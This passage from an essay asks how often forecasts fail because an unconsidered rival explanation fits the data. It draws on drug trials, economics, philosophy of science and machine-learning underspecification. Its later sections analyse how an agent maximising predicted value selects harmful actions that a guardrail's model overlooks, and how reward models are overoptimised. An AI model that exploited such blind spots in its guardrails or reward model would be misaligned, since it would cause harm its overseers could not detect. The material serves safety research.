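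The team counted a pair as agreeing if the two estimates differed by less than 1.96 times their combined standard error. Two unbiased studies of the same question would agree by this test 95 percent of the time. Of the 32 pairs, 24 agreed. In two others, the insurance databases gave conflicting results, so the team had no single estimate to compare. The remaining six are listed below, with tentative explanations from the project's own analyses. A hazard ratio is the rate of bad outcomes on the drug divided by the rate on the alternative, so a value below 1 means a lower rate on the drug.

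| Trial | Condition | Hazard ratio in the trial | Hazard ratio from claims | Probable reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.13 | Trial patients had to stop their earlier treatment |
| POET-COPD | Chronic lung disease | 0.83 | 1.02 | The same |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 1.02 | Claims recorded the outcome poorly |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.81 | Patients on the costly new drug were better off |
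| ONTARGET | High blood pressure | 1.01 | 0.83 | Unclear, although the imitation was close |
| EINSTEIN PE | Blood clots in the lung | 1.12 | 0.67 | Possibly chance |

Chance alone would produce one or two misses in 30 pairs, so six is too many. The count can also make the method look more accurate than it is, because an imprecise estimate can count as agreeing even when it is far from the trial result. For a kidney drug, the trial found a hazard ratio of 0.61 and the claims data gave 0.80, but the pair counts as agreeing because the claims estimate had a wide range, from 0.52 to 1.26.

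The team later sorted the trials by how closely claims data could imitate their design. Results agreed for 88 percent of the 16 closest imitations and 69 percent of the rest. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* analyses 29 of the trials. According to Wang and colleagues, much of the variation came from three features that claims data cannot reproduce: treatment that starts in hospital, patients having to stop an earlier medicine when they join the trial, and drugs that work slowly. In their own review of 106 pairs from 49 studies, 79 percent of all pairs and 87 percent of the closest imitations agreed by the same test.

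### Forecasts made before the answer was known

Almost none of these studies were forecasts in the ordinary sense. Wang and colleagues note that researchers carried out every imitation in their review after the trial's result was published, and only 35 percent of the studies had a public protocol. An analyst who already knows the result can adjust the method until it produces that result, even without meaning to.

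RCT-DUPLICATE therefore also predicted the results of seven trials that were still running. Wang and Schneeweiss presented the results so far in the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026). Six trials have finished, and the forecasts agreed with four of them.

| Trial | Forecast from claims, before adjustment | Forecast after adjustment | Result of the trial |
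|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| SOUL | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SEPRA | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| GRADE | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The forecast for SOUL is the most impressive success. In the raw claims, patients on the new diabetes drug had 46 percent fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than the comparison group. Most of that gap came from differences between the patients, and the adjustment removed almost exactly the right amount. PRONOUNCE is much weaker evidence, because the trial ended early and its range, from 0.59 to 2.79, was compatible with nearly any forecast. There were two misses. The forecast for COBRRA-VTE had the right direction but understated the effect, and the forecast for GRADE was no difference, but the trial found one. Six results are too few for a reliable rate, though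 two misses in six is no better than the record of the studies done in hindsight.

Wang and colleagues also cite an older set of 16 questions about mortality, collected by Hemkens and colleagues, in which the observational studies appeared before the trials. On average, the observational studies made treatments look 31 percent better than the trials did. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because Hemkens and colleagues set the direction of each comparison so that the observational study always favoured the treatment. This selects estimates that chance pushed in that direction, so later trials will tend to show smaller benefits even if nobody made a systematic error.

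### Job training and advertising

Economists were making this kind of comparison by 1986, when Robert LaLonde studied the National Supported Work programme. The programme had given job training to people with very poor prospects, such as former prisoners and drug addicts, and had chosen participants by lottery. Imbens and Xu (2024) retell the study and repeat it with modern tools in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. Measured against the lottery's control group, training raised annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced that control group with people from national surveys and applied the statistical methods economists used at the time. The resulting estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative.

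The men in the surveys were very different from those in the programme. The trainees had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the two main survey samples had earned $14,000 and $19,000. An analyst has to estimate what the trainees would have earned without the training, and each method gave a different estimate. LaLonde also found that goodness-of-fit tests gave little help in choosing the methods that came close to the result from the lottery. The economists Heckman and Hotz replied that specification tests could at least eliminate the worst methods. Imbens and Xu agree but say that such tests could not distinguish between the many methods that fit reasonably well and rest on different assumptions.

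Modern methods do better on some versions of the data. For a subset of the men often used in later research, the lottery gives an effect of $1,794, and several modern methods come close to that with one of the two survey samples. They fail with the other sample or with LaLonde's original men. Imbens and Xu doubt even the successes. They used the same methods to estimate the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before the training took place. The true effect is zero, and the lottery's control group gives roughly zero, but every method using the survey samples gave a large negative effect. An economist without the lottery's result would therefore have had no good reason to believe the estimate that turned out to be right.

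More data did not solve the problem for advertising. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 experiments in which Facebook withheld an advertisement from a random group of users. They ignored that group and tried to estimate the advertisement's effect by comparing users who had seen it with eligible users who had not. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user. The table gives the median "lift", the percentage by which an advertisement increased some action.

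| Action by the user | Lift in the experiments | Estimate by machine learning | Estimate by matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Facebook's auction shows an advertisement to the users most likely to respond, and many of them would have bought the product anyway. Gordon and colleagues chose their methods to correct for this. They attribute the methods' errors to missing data, since advertising platforms do not usually store the auction details that would explain why one user saw the advertisement and another did not.

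### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested a forecast that had led doctors to prescribe drugs that killed some patients. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death, and doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) explain in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. Doctors reasoned that the extra beats sometimes set off a fatal rhythm, so fewer extra beats should mean fewer deaths.

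Researchers had tried to test this in the 1970s and 1980s, but according to Wiki Journal Club, a site that summarises important trials, those studies were too small to settle the question. At least three hypotheses fitted what doctors had seen.

| Hypothesis | Do patients with more extra beats die more often? | Do the drugs reduce extra beats? | Forecast for deaths if doctors give the drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
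| Extra beats set off fatal rhythms | Yes | Yes | Fewer |
| Extra beats are only a sign of a damaged heart | Yes | Yes | No change |
| The drugs themselves can provoke fatal rhythms in a damaged heart | Yes | Yes | More |

CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) lists entry criteria that included a heart attack in the previous two years and at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients for whom it did entered the trial itself, so the treatment had appeared to work for everyone in it. They were then randomly assigned to continue with a drug or get a placebo.

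In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* lists the group sizes from the later full report as 755 patients on one of the two drugs and 743 on a placebo. After ten months on average, 8.3 percent of the patients on a drug had died (about 63 people), compared with 3.5 percent of those on a placebo (about 26). That is about one additional death for every 21 patients who took a drug, even though the drugs had kept suppressing the extra beats.

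The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, but that part too ended early, in August 1991, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. A later account by some of the investigators, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, gives two reasons: patients had an excessive death rate in their first two weeks on the drug, and the trial had little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

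Doctors already knew of the rival explanation that proved right. Since the 1960s, they had known that quinidine, an older drug for irregular heartbeats, sometimes provoked dangerous rhythms. But they thought this mainly endangered patients who were already very ill, so they gave it too little weight for patients who were less ill. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because the patients in CAST had only a moderate risk of dying from an abnormal rhythm.

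The earlier data also didn't make the rival explanations exactly equivalent, since enough treated patients would have revealed the extra deaths. But in a trial with 100 patients in each group, the CAST death rates imply about eight deaths on the drug and three or four on the placebo, a gap that chance could easily produce. A doctor in a clinic had even less evidence, because the extra beats disappeared from the patient's recording and a damaged heart was enough to explain a later death.

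### Three different rates

The share of forecasts that missed ranges from about a fifth to well over half in these comparisons. This rate is the easiest to measure but the least relevant to the problem of a missing hypothesis, one that nobody had thought of. A forecast can miss because the sample was small, somebody recorded the outcome badly, or the trial tested a slightly different action. Only some misses happen because a rival hypothesis fitted the past data as well as the favoured one did, and only some of those involve a rival that nobody had thought of. Such a rival would defeat even a guardrail containing every explanation people have proposed.

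The six misses in RCT-DUPLICATE, 20 percent of the 30 pairs with a usable estimate, seem to have had different causes. In the trials of lung disease and heart failure, the most likely cause was a flaw in how the claims study imitated the trial. SAVOR-TIMI is a clear case of a rival explanation that fitted the data. The claims did not record wealth, so "the drug protects the heart" and "wealthier patients get the drug" both explained the lower rate of heart disease. Wang and Schneeweiss had expected this problem because the comparison drug was much cheaper. ONTARGET may be another such case, and so may EINSTEIN PE if its miss was not due to chance. A rival explanation that fitted the data therefore accounts for one to three misses, or 3 to 10 percent of the pairs. At most one or two of the 30 pairs could involve a rival explanation nobody had considered, and perhaps none did.

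These numbers are rough, since Wang and Schneeweiss say that differences in design, chance and hidden differences between patients are hard to separate. The other cases are similar, though, and none of these well-documented failures needed an explanation that was new to the field. The lottery exposed large errors in LaLonde's estimates, and the experiments did the same for Facebook's, but economists had worried for years about unmeasured differences between participants and everyone else. In CAST, the rival explanation was already in the medical literature.

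That finding is open to doubt because, after a forecast fails, researchers look for an explanation among the causes they know, and they usually find one that fits. The lithium-7 explanation for Castle Bravo's yield persisted in this way for decades. Researchers could easily record a miss that came from an unknown mechanism as confounding or bad luck, so unconceived rivals are probably more common in such samples than they appear.

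An explanation can also be only partly thought of. Gordon and colleagues knew that Facebook selects its audience, but they could not model the selection accurately enough to correct for it. A guardrail whose hypotheses include "the people who saw this were different" would have reason to doubt the estimate of 24 percent, and that may be enough to prevent harm even if the guardrail could not replace the estimate with 5 percent.

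### Which actions get tested

The way people choose which actions to test distorts all three rates. Trials are expensive, and an ethics committee will normally allow one only if informed people disagree about the answer. Nobody runs a trial to find out whether insulin helps children with type 1 diabetes, for example. Forecasts that everyone trusts are therefore rarely counted. Most of them are presumably right, so the measured failure rate is higher than the rate for all forecasts.

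Other choices lower the failure rate. The RCT-DUPLICATE team picked trials that claims data seemed able to imitate, and they describe their sample as highly selected. The trials also tested drugs whose makers were seeking approval, so earlier testing had already removed many dangerous candidates. This matters for designing a guardrail, which depends on how often an action that looked safe turned out to be harmful. Among the 30 pairs, three of the misses were too pessimistic about the drug and three were too optimistic, and none of the 30 trials found a clear excess of bad outcomes. Zero in 30 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 10 percent, and because the drugs had already passed a safety screen, it is weak evidence about unscreened actions.

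The other samples are skewed in other ways. Gordon and colleagues warn that advertisers who run experiments probably differ from those who don't. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* compares the two kinds of study on 346 questions, but it uses only meta-analyses that combined both, which it acknowledges probably favours questions with little evidence. Actions that look too dangerous to try never enter any sample, so nobody learns how many of the forecasts about them were wrong.

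The most important limitation is that the tested actions were hardly new. Patients had already taken the drugs in the insurance records, and users had already seen the advertisements. The analyst had to work out which differences the action had caused. The double opening has no such outcomes to interpret. The closest case in these sources is a proposal Wang and Schneeweiss made in the webinar for extending a drug to new uses. The analyst first imitates a completed trial of the old use and measures the error, then studies the new use with the same data and methods. The analyst then corrects the result by assuming that the error will be about the same, which the slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy label "Untestable assumption!" Their easiest example moves from preventing clots after hip replacements to preventing them after knee replacements. A harder one moves from surgical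 patients to people who have already had a clot, and also changes the comparison drug.

That assumption is reasonable for knees. It becomes less reasonable as the new action differs more from the old one, and a low failure rate among small steps is not reliable evidence about a large one. The first six people to receive the antibody TGN1412, in 2006, became critically ill after animal tests had given little warning. Such cases show that forecasts for really new actions can fail badly, but people remember them because they failed, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate either.

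### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Trials can't show how often a whole field has overlooked an explanation, because scientists may not discover the omission for decades. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford turned to the history of science instead. Scientists often argue for a theory by listing the possible explanations and eliminating all but one, which works only if the true explanation is on the list. Stanford argues that in fundamental science it usually wasn't. Scientists repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of, and later scientists accepted a different one that the original evidence had supported just as well.

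Stanford's main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this view, a child resembles its parent because the parent's body helped make the particles. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, which the parent's body merely carried. Stanford finds similar blind spots in the later theories of Francis Galton and August Weismann.

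Darwin's theory and its rival disagree about what would happen if one animal's ovaries were moved into another, which nobody had successfully done at the time. In ordinary breeding, a mother's ovaries and the rest of her body always come together, so it is hard to tell which determines her offspring's traits. In 1909 the biologists William Castle and John Phillips moved the ovaries of a black guinea pig into a white one and mated her with a white male. On Darwin's theory, particles from the white body should have influenced the young, but all of them were black.

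Stanford's argument is about theorists' ability to think of all the possible theories, whereas the older complaint is that most past theories turned out to be false. A modern theory may be far better than Darwin's, but if the people choosing it are no better at imagining rivals than past theorists were, its success so far is weak evidence that no serious rival exists.

One reply is that scientists are now better at finding rival theories, because there are far more of them, they have better instruments, and they compete to overturn each other's work. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach points out that at least 80 percent of all scientific work has taken place since 1950, and argues that the most successful theories have hardly changed in that time. If serious rivals were common, all this extra searching should have found more of them. Stanford answered in 2015 that modern science may search less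 widely, because peer review and competition for grants reward work that extends accepted theories. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by a count of the alternatives that scientists actually considered. Fahrbach's is the stronger for questions that thousands of people have worked on, but it gives much less reassurance about a combination of circumstances that nobody had reason to study until someone proposed to create it.

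Critics also object that the examples are unrepresentative, because they come from three theorists working on one puzzling subject at a time when nobody could see a gene. The claims that blood circulates and that microbes cause cholera have survived every later discovery. Stanford largely accepts this limit and aims the argument at fundamental theories about things far removed from observation. But that makes the argument less relevant to most of the forecasts in the trials, which concern whether a drug prevents heart attacks and do not require a deep theory of matter or life. The examples were also chosen because they failed, so they cannot show what fraction of theories turn out to be wrong.

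The third reply is that later theories keep much of what came before. John Worrall's well-known example is Augustin Fresnel's theory of light. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic substance filling all of space. Physicists later abandoned the substance, but Fresnel's equations for reflected light reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Stanford responds that people can't tell which part of a theory will last until its replacement has arrived. Even Maxwell was confident that the substance existed.

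This reply is less useful than it seems for deciding whether to act. A new theory has to reproduce the old one's successes, so the two agree where people have tested the old one well, but they disagree under new conditions. Newton's mechanics still gives excellent forecasts for bridges and cannonballs, but its errors become large near the speed of light, where nobody had made measurements when physicists first trusted it. The survival of old equations is therefore good evidence about familiar actions but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones.

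Stanford therefore provides evidence, which the trials cannot, that capable people with good data have missed whole classes of explanation without any sign that they had. That is enough to reject a rate of zero for unconceived rivals, but it doesn't justify a high rate for everyday decisions, where the documented failures mostly involved explanations that somebody had already proposed. A plant's engineers are more likely to have heard of R and dismissed it than never to have thought of it.

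## How often do trained models that fit equally well disagree on new inputs?

Machine learning allows a more direct count of these disagreements than the history of science does, because engineers can train the same model many times. They can check that the copies fit equally well, give them all the same unfamiliar inputs, and see how often their answers differ.

### Fifty image classifiers

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other inputs.

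In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes arbitrary details of training such as the network's starting weights. The table gives the copies' average accuracy on ordinary photographs, on heavily distorted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

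| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The spread depends heavily on the kind of change. The copies' scores differed about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs, but hardly differed on ObjectNet. Two copies with the same score can still give different answers. On ObjectNet, a typical pair disagreed on 51 percent of the images, compared with 25 percent for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. This matters for a guardrail because it has to judge one action at a time, and a good average score doesn't guarantee that it will judge a particular action correctly.

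In the second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They tested the copies on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the usual test, by more than chance would easily explain. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the real frequency of disease about equally well, but their calibration differed markedly on the new camera. Checking the model's probabilities on familiar data, as a careful guardrail designer would, did not reveal this difference.

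A simpler case in the same paper shows how such differences arise. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infectious person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine that difference but not β or D separately. D'Amour and colleagues found that models that fitted the same early data could forecast peaks orders of magnitude apart. The figures below illustrate this with two such models.

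| | Infectious for 2 days | Infectious for 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| β, new infections per infectious person per day | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Early growth rate per day | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Share of the population infectious at the peak | 1.5% | 30% |
| Growth rate if people halve their contacts early on | −0.20 | +0.025 |

Halving contacts halves the transmission rate, β. The epidemic then dies out under one model and keeps growing under the other, although both fit every case count so far. Epidemiologists use other evidence to choose between them, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

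### One hundred language models

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen had reported a more extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

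On the usual test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second sentence's words. That rule often works, but it fails when the subject and object change places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor." On pairs like these, the copies scored from 0 to 66 percent, where guessing would give 50.

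The shortcut and the grammatical rule behave much like S and R. Ordinary training examples seldom distinguish them, and small chance differences in training determined how much each copy relied on one or the other. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that copies favoring the shortcut and copies favoring the rule lie in separate basins. Small changes to the weights cannot turn one kind into the other without passing through networks that fit worse. A sampler that moves in small steps could therefore explore one kind thoroughly and never reach the other.

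The special test has six main categories of sentence, and the copies were reasonably consistent on five of them. The range from 0 to 66 percent covers only the most variable part of a test designed to expose failures, so quoting it alone exaggerates how often the copies disagreed.

### What later work changed

Later studies separated real differences between copies from chance differences in their scores on a finite test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. The standard deviation was only 0.034 percentage points. On sketches of the same kinds of object it was more than seven times as large, at 0.257 points. The copies are therefore even more alike on familiar data than their test scores suggest,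 and the extra disagreement on unfamiliar data is real. Jordan says that nobody knows why it appears.

An engineer also can't count on finding a good copy by keeping the one with the best score. In Jordan's experiments with small images, copies that did well on one half of the test set did no better than average on the other half once training was complete. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured a stricter property, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that tiny changes will not alter the model's answer. For handwritten digits, copies that scored well on one test set also scored well on a second, but for images of frost on Mars, the correlation between scores on the two sets was as low as 0.31.

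Larger language models give some reason for optimism. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs and found that copies of the same size, trained with different random seeds, generally had similar accuracy on standard tests. There were only two outliers, both of which had sudden jumps in error during training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that copies give to the next word. Late in training, copies of the larger models grew more alike again, but copies of the smaller ones never did. Even so, agreement was less reliable for rare words than for common ones. We would expect this if the training data determine how models handle what the data cover often, and chance determines the rest. A novel action is an extreme case of what the data do not cover.

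### Orbits without gravity

Copies of one model trained with different random seeds can disagree. A model can also fit extremely well while having learned something other than the law behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues studied this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position for solar systems outside its training data.

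Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits well, by describing them as ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained them with the force of gravity. To test whether the network had learned about this force, Vafa and colleagues designed an inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalises from a few new examples.

The probe is easiest to follow with the board game Othello, which they also studied. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researcher randomly assigns each possible board a label of 0 or 1, fine-tunes the trained model on a few labelled games, and records its predictions for the others, repeating this with many random labellings. A model that relies on the board should give the same prediction for any two games that have reached the same board, and should often give different predictions when the boards differ. Because the labels are arbitrary,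 the probe measures which games the model treats as alike, not whether its predictions are correct.

For planetary orbits, the test must handle continuous quantities, since the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues created 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of that state, fine-tuned the network on each, and compared it with a reference model that had direct access to the state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

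They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All five formulas were nonsensical, and three did not contain the distance. The reference model gave the correct law every time.

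That comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the network, because the reference model received the masses directly. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so very little about its mass can be inferred from its positions. Distances can be calculated from positions, though, so the missing masses cannot explain why three of the five formulas left distance out.

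The Othello results suggest that the networks had instead learned enough about the board to tell which moves were legal, but not the whole board. Their top choice of next move was legal about 90 percent of the time or more. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which exactly the same moves were legal. Training had rewarded the network for predicting moves, which doesn't require distinguishing between boards that allow the same next moves. The difference matters for other questions, such as which player has more pieces.

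### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure came from avoidable design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead. Small errors then built up over long forecasts, and they fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training. The new network predicted orbits well, but it had still learned something closer to Kepler's geometric description of orbits than to Newton's law of gravity.

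The deciding factor was context length, the number of past positions the network can use. Two positions are enough in principle to apply Newton's law, because they give the planet's location and velocity. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues looked for both accounts inside the trained networks by testing how well a linear formula could recover the relevant quantities from the networks' internal activity, with a value of 1 meaning perfect recovery.

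| Past positions available | Reading of the force | Reading of the ellipse's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, because a fitted ellipse is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two points. An engineer who chose the network with the lowest error on held-out orbits would therefore choose a Keplerian one. This is a little worse than the case of S and R, which score equally well.

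Suppose a passing object knocks a planet into a new orbit. The network with two positions needs only the planet's location and velocity after the collision to keep predicting its path. The network with 100 positions has to fit one ellipse to points from two different orbits, which it never had to do in training. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian kind of network will cope better with such unfamiliar situations. Their method shows that a quantity can be read from inside a network, but not that the network uses it. It also works only for researchers who already know which quantities to look for, such as the gravitational force.

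### Pairs of genes

An example from biology is closer to the two valves. Biologists can switch on one gene, or two at once, in cultured cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. They cannot test every combination, so several groups have trained large neural networks to predict the effects of the untested ones.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven such networks on an experiment with 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained the networks on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other half. They compared these predictions with an additive rule, which sums the changes caused by each gene alone. The rule uses no data on pairs, but it had a lower average error than any of the networks.

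The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how often a combination does something that its parts do not, which the theorems left open. For each pair, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined 1,000 genes and asked whether the measured change differed from the sum by more than noise would explain. It did in 5,035 of 124,000 cases, or about 4 percent. In most of these, the two genes together did less than the sum. In about 0.6 percent of all cases they did more, which is the kind of interaction that R describes. These rates cover only 124 of the 4,950 possible pairs, in one type of cancer cell, and are not evidence about pipes. Still, interactions can be rare among single effects but common among actions, since the additive rule was detectably wrong for an average of about 40 genes per pair.

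The networks were little help in finding those genes. None identified interactions better than a rule that predicts no change from untreated cells. They rarely predicted that two genes would do more together than the sum of their separate effects, and those predictions were seldom right. The forecast with the lowest average error came from a rule that cannot predict any interaction. Rare interactions add little to an average error, much as rare double openings added little evidence to the plant's log.

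Newer tests with more data support similar conclusions. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on gene pairs absent from training. It counted how often the models predicted the wrong direction of change for the genes that responded most strongly.

| Genes of the pair that appeared elsewhere in training | Strong responses predicted in the wrong direction |
|---|---|
| Neither | About 36% |
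| One | About 29% |
| Both | About 23% |

The models got the direction of nearly a quarter of the largest effects wrong, even though both genes were familiar and only the combination was new. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so the models had learned something useful. Mao and colleagues also found that average error can be misleading. When they held out single genes unlike those in training, rather than genes chosen at random, the average error fell by about 10 percent, but the models became 23 percent worse at identifying the genes most affected.

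*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 data sets. For interventions on single genes absent from training, the correlation between predicted and measured gene activity was above 0.95 on most data sets, mainly because most genes hardly change, so a model can score well by describing an untreated cell. But most methods were poor at identifying which genes an intervention changed. PerturbNet did much better than the others at this, so the weakness does not seem inherent in the problem.

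Researchers have not settled how far behind the networks are. Zhu and Jerby (2025), in *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects*, report a model that outperforms several of the earlier networks, though they too say that common measures make trivial models look predictive. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that some newer measures favour the large networks and describes the question as undecided.

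In a related task, the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest, asked teams to predict how unfamiliar types of human cell respond when researchers suppress a gene. An entry scores 0 if it predicts the average response every time and 1 if it does as well as repeating the experiment. The median score among the 1,458 teams on the validation leaderboard was 0.071. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents under human direction that more than doubled its score in 34 days, from 0.104 to 0.234, and finished 123rd. That score is still much closer to predicting the average response than to repeating the experiment.

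### Choosing actions by optimisation

All these studies chose new inputs without considering any particular model's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues warned that an agent that searches for the most rewarding action may do worse, and a small example shows how much worse.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions, of which 900 are ordinary, harmless and worth at most 5 points each. The other 100 are drastic and worth 10 points each if nothing goes wrong, but half of them each cause harm that subtracts 100 points. The agent's model predicts the harm from 40 of those 50 actions but not from the other 10.

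| Kind of action | Number | Value according to the model | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | At most 5 | The same |
| Drastic and harmless | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Drastic, harm recognised | 40 | −90 | −90 |
| Drastic, harm overlooked | 10 | 10 | −90 |

The model is wrong about only 1 percent of the actions. A guardrail that uses the same model blocks the 40 actions it identifies as harmful and allows the other 960, so an agent picking at random from the allowed actions would cause harm about 1 percent of the time. But an agent that maximises predicted value picks from the 60 actions that the model rates at 10. Ten of these are harmful, so its chance of causing harm is 17 percent. Its predicted gain is 10 points, but on average it loses almost 7. If it takes ten different actions from this group, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 86 percent.

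Most of this increase comes from the assumption that drastic actions are both more rewarding and more dangerous. If the 50 harmful actions were spread evenly over all 1,000, regardless of value, the rate among the highest-rated actions would stay near 1 percent. Optimisation therefore makes the problem much worse only if hidden danger is correlated with apparent value. It often is, because an action with large effects has more ways both to help and to harm. The exploding bandit was designed to have this correlation.

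Optimisation can also exploit errors unrelated to how drastic an action is. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple kind of network mathematically and showed that, for any one trained copy, they could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled its error but left other copies with the same accuracy almost unaffected. A random shift of that size would be very unlikely to point in the harmful direction, but a search guided by the copy's own errors finds it.

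The AI agents in the virtual-cell contest faced a practical version of this problem. They could submit only two entries a day for official scoring, so they chose between candidates with a local imitation of the official score. One early entry gained six times as much on the local score as on the official one. Wang and colleagues attributed such gaps partly to the local score giving credit that the official one did not, and noted that picking the best of many candidates partly selected for noise. The gap narrowed as the agents used official results to rebuild the local score, and the correlation between the two scores rose from 0.24 to about 0.8. A guardrail could improve in the same way only if it were updated with the real outcomes of the actions it had approved, and some of those actions might already have caused damage such as burst pipes.

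### Reward models under pressure

Researchers have measured the selection effect most directly in reward models. A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use it to train language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. They pretrained five networks with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 models had nearly equal accuracy on held-out data. For example, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent on a task of judging summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

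They then had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to pick the best. For summaries and for chat, two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers more than half the time. This figure alone exaggerates the problem, because some of the 16 answers may be almost equally good. The scores are stronger evidence, since reward models with different pretraining rated the chosen answers significantly lower than the model that had chosen them did, and the gap persisted in larger models. The gap was smaller between reward models with the same pretraining, because they shared some of the errors that came from it.

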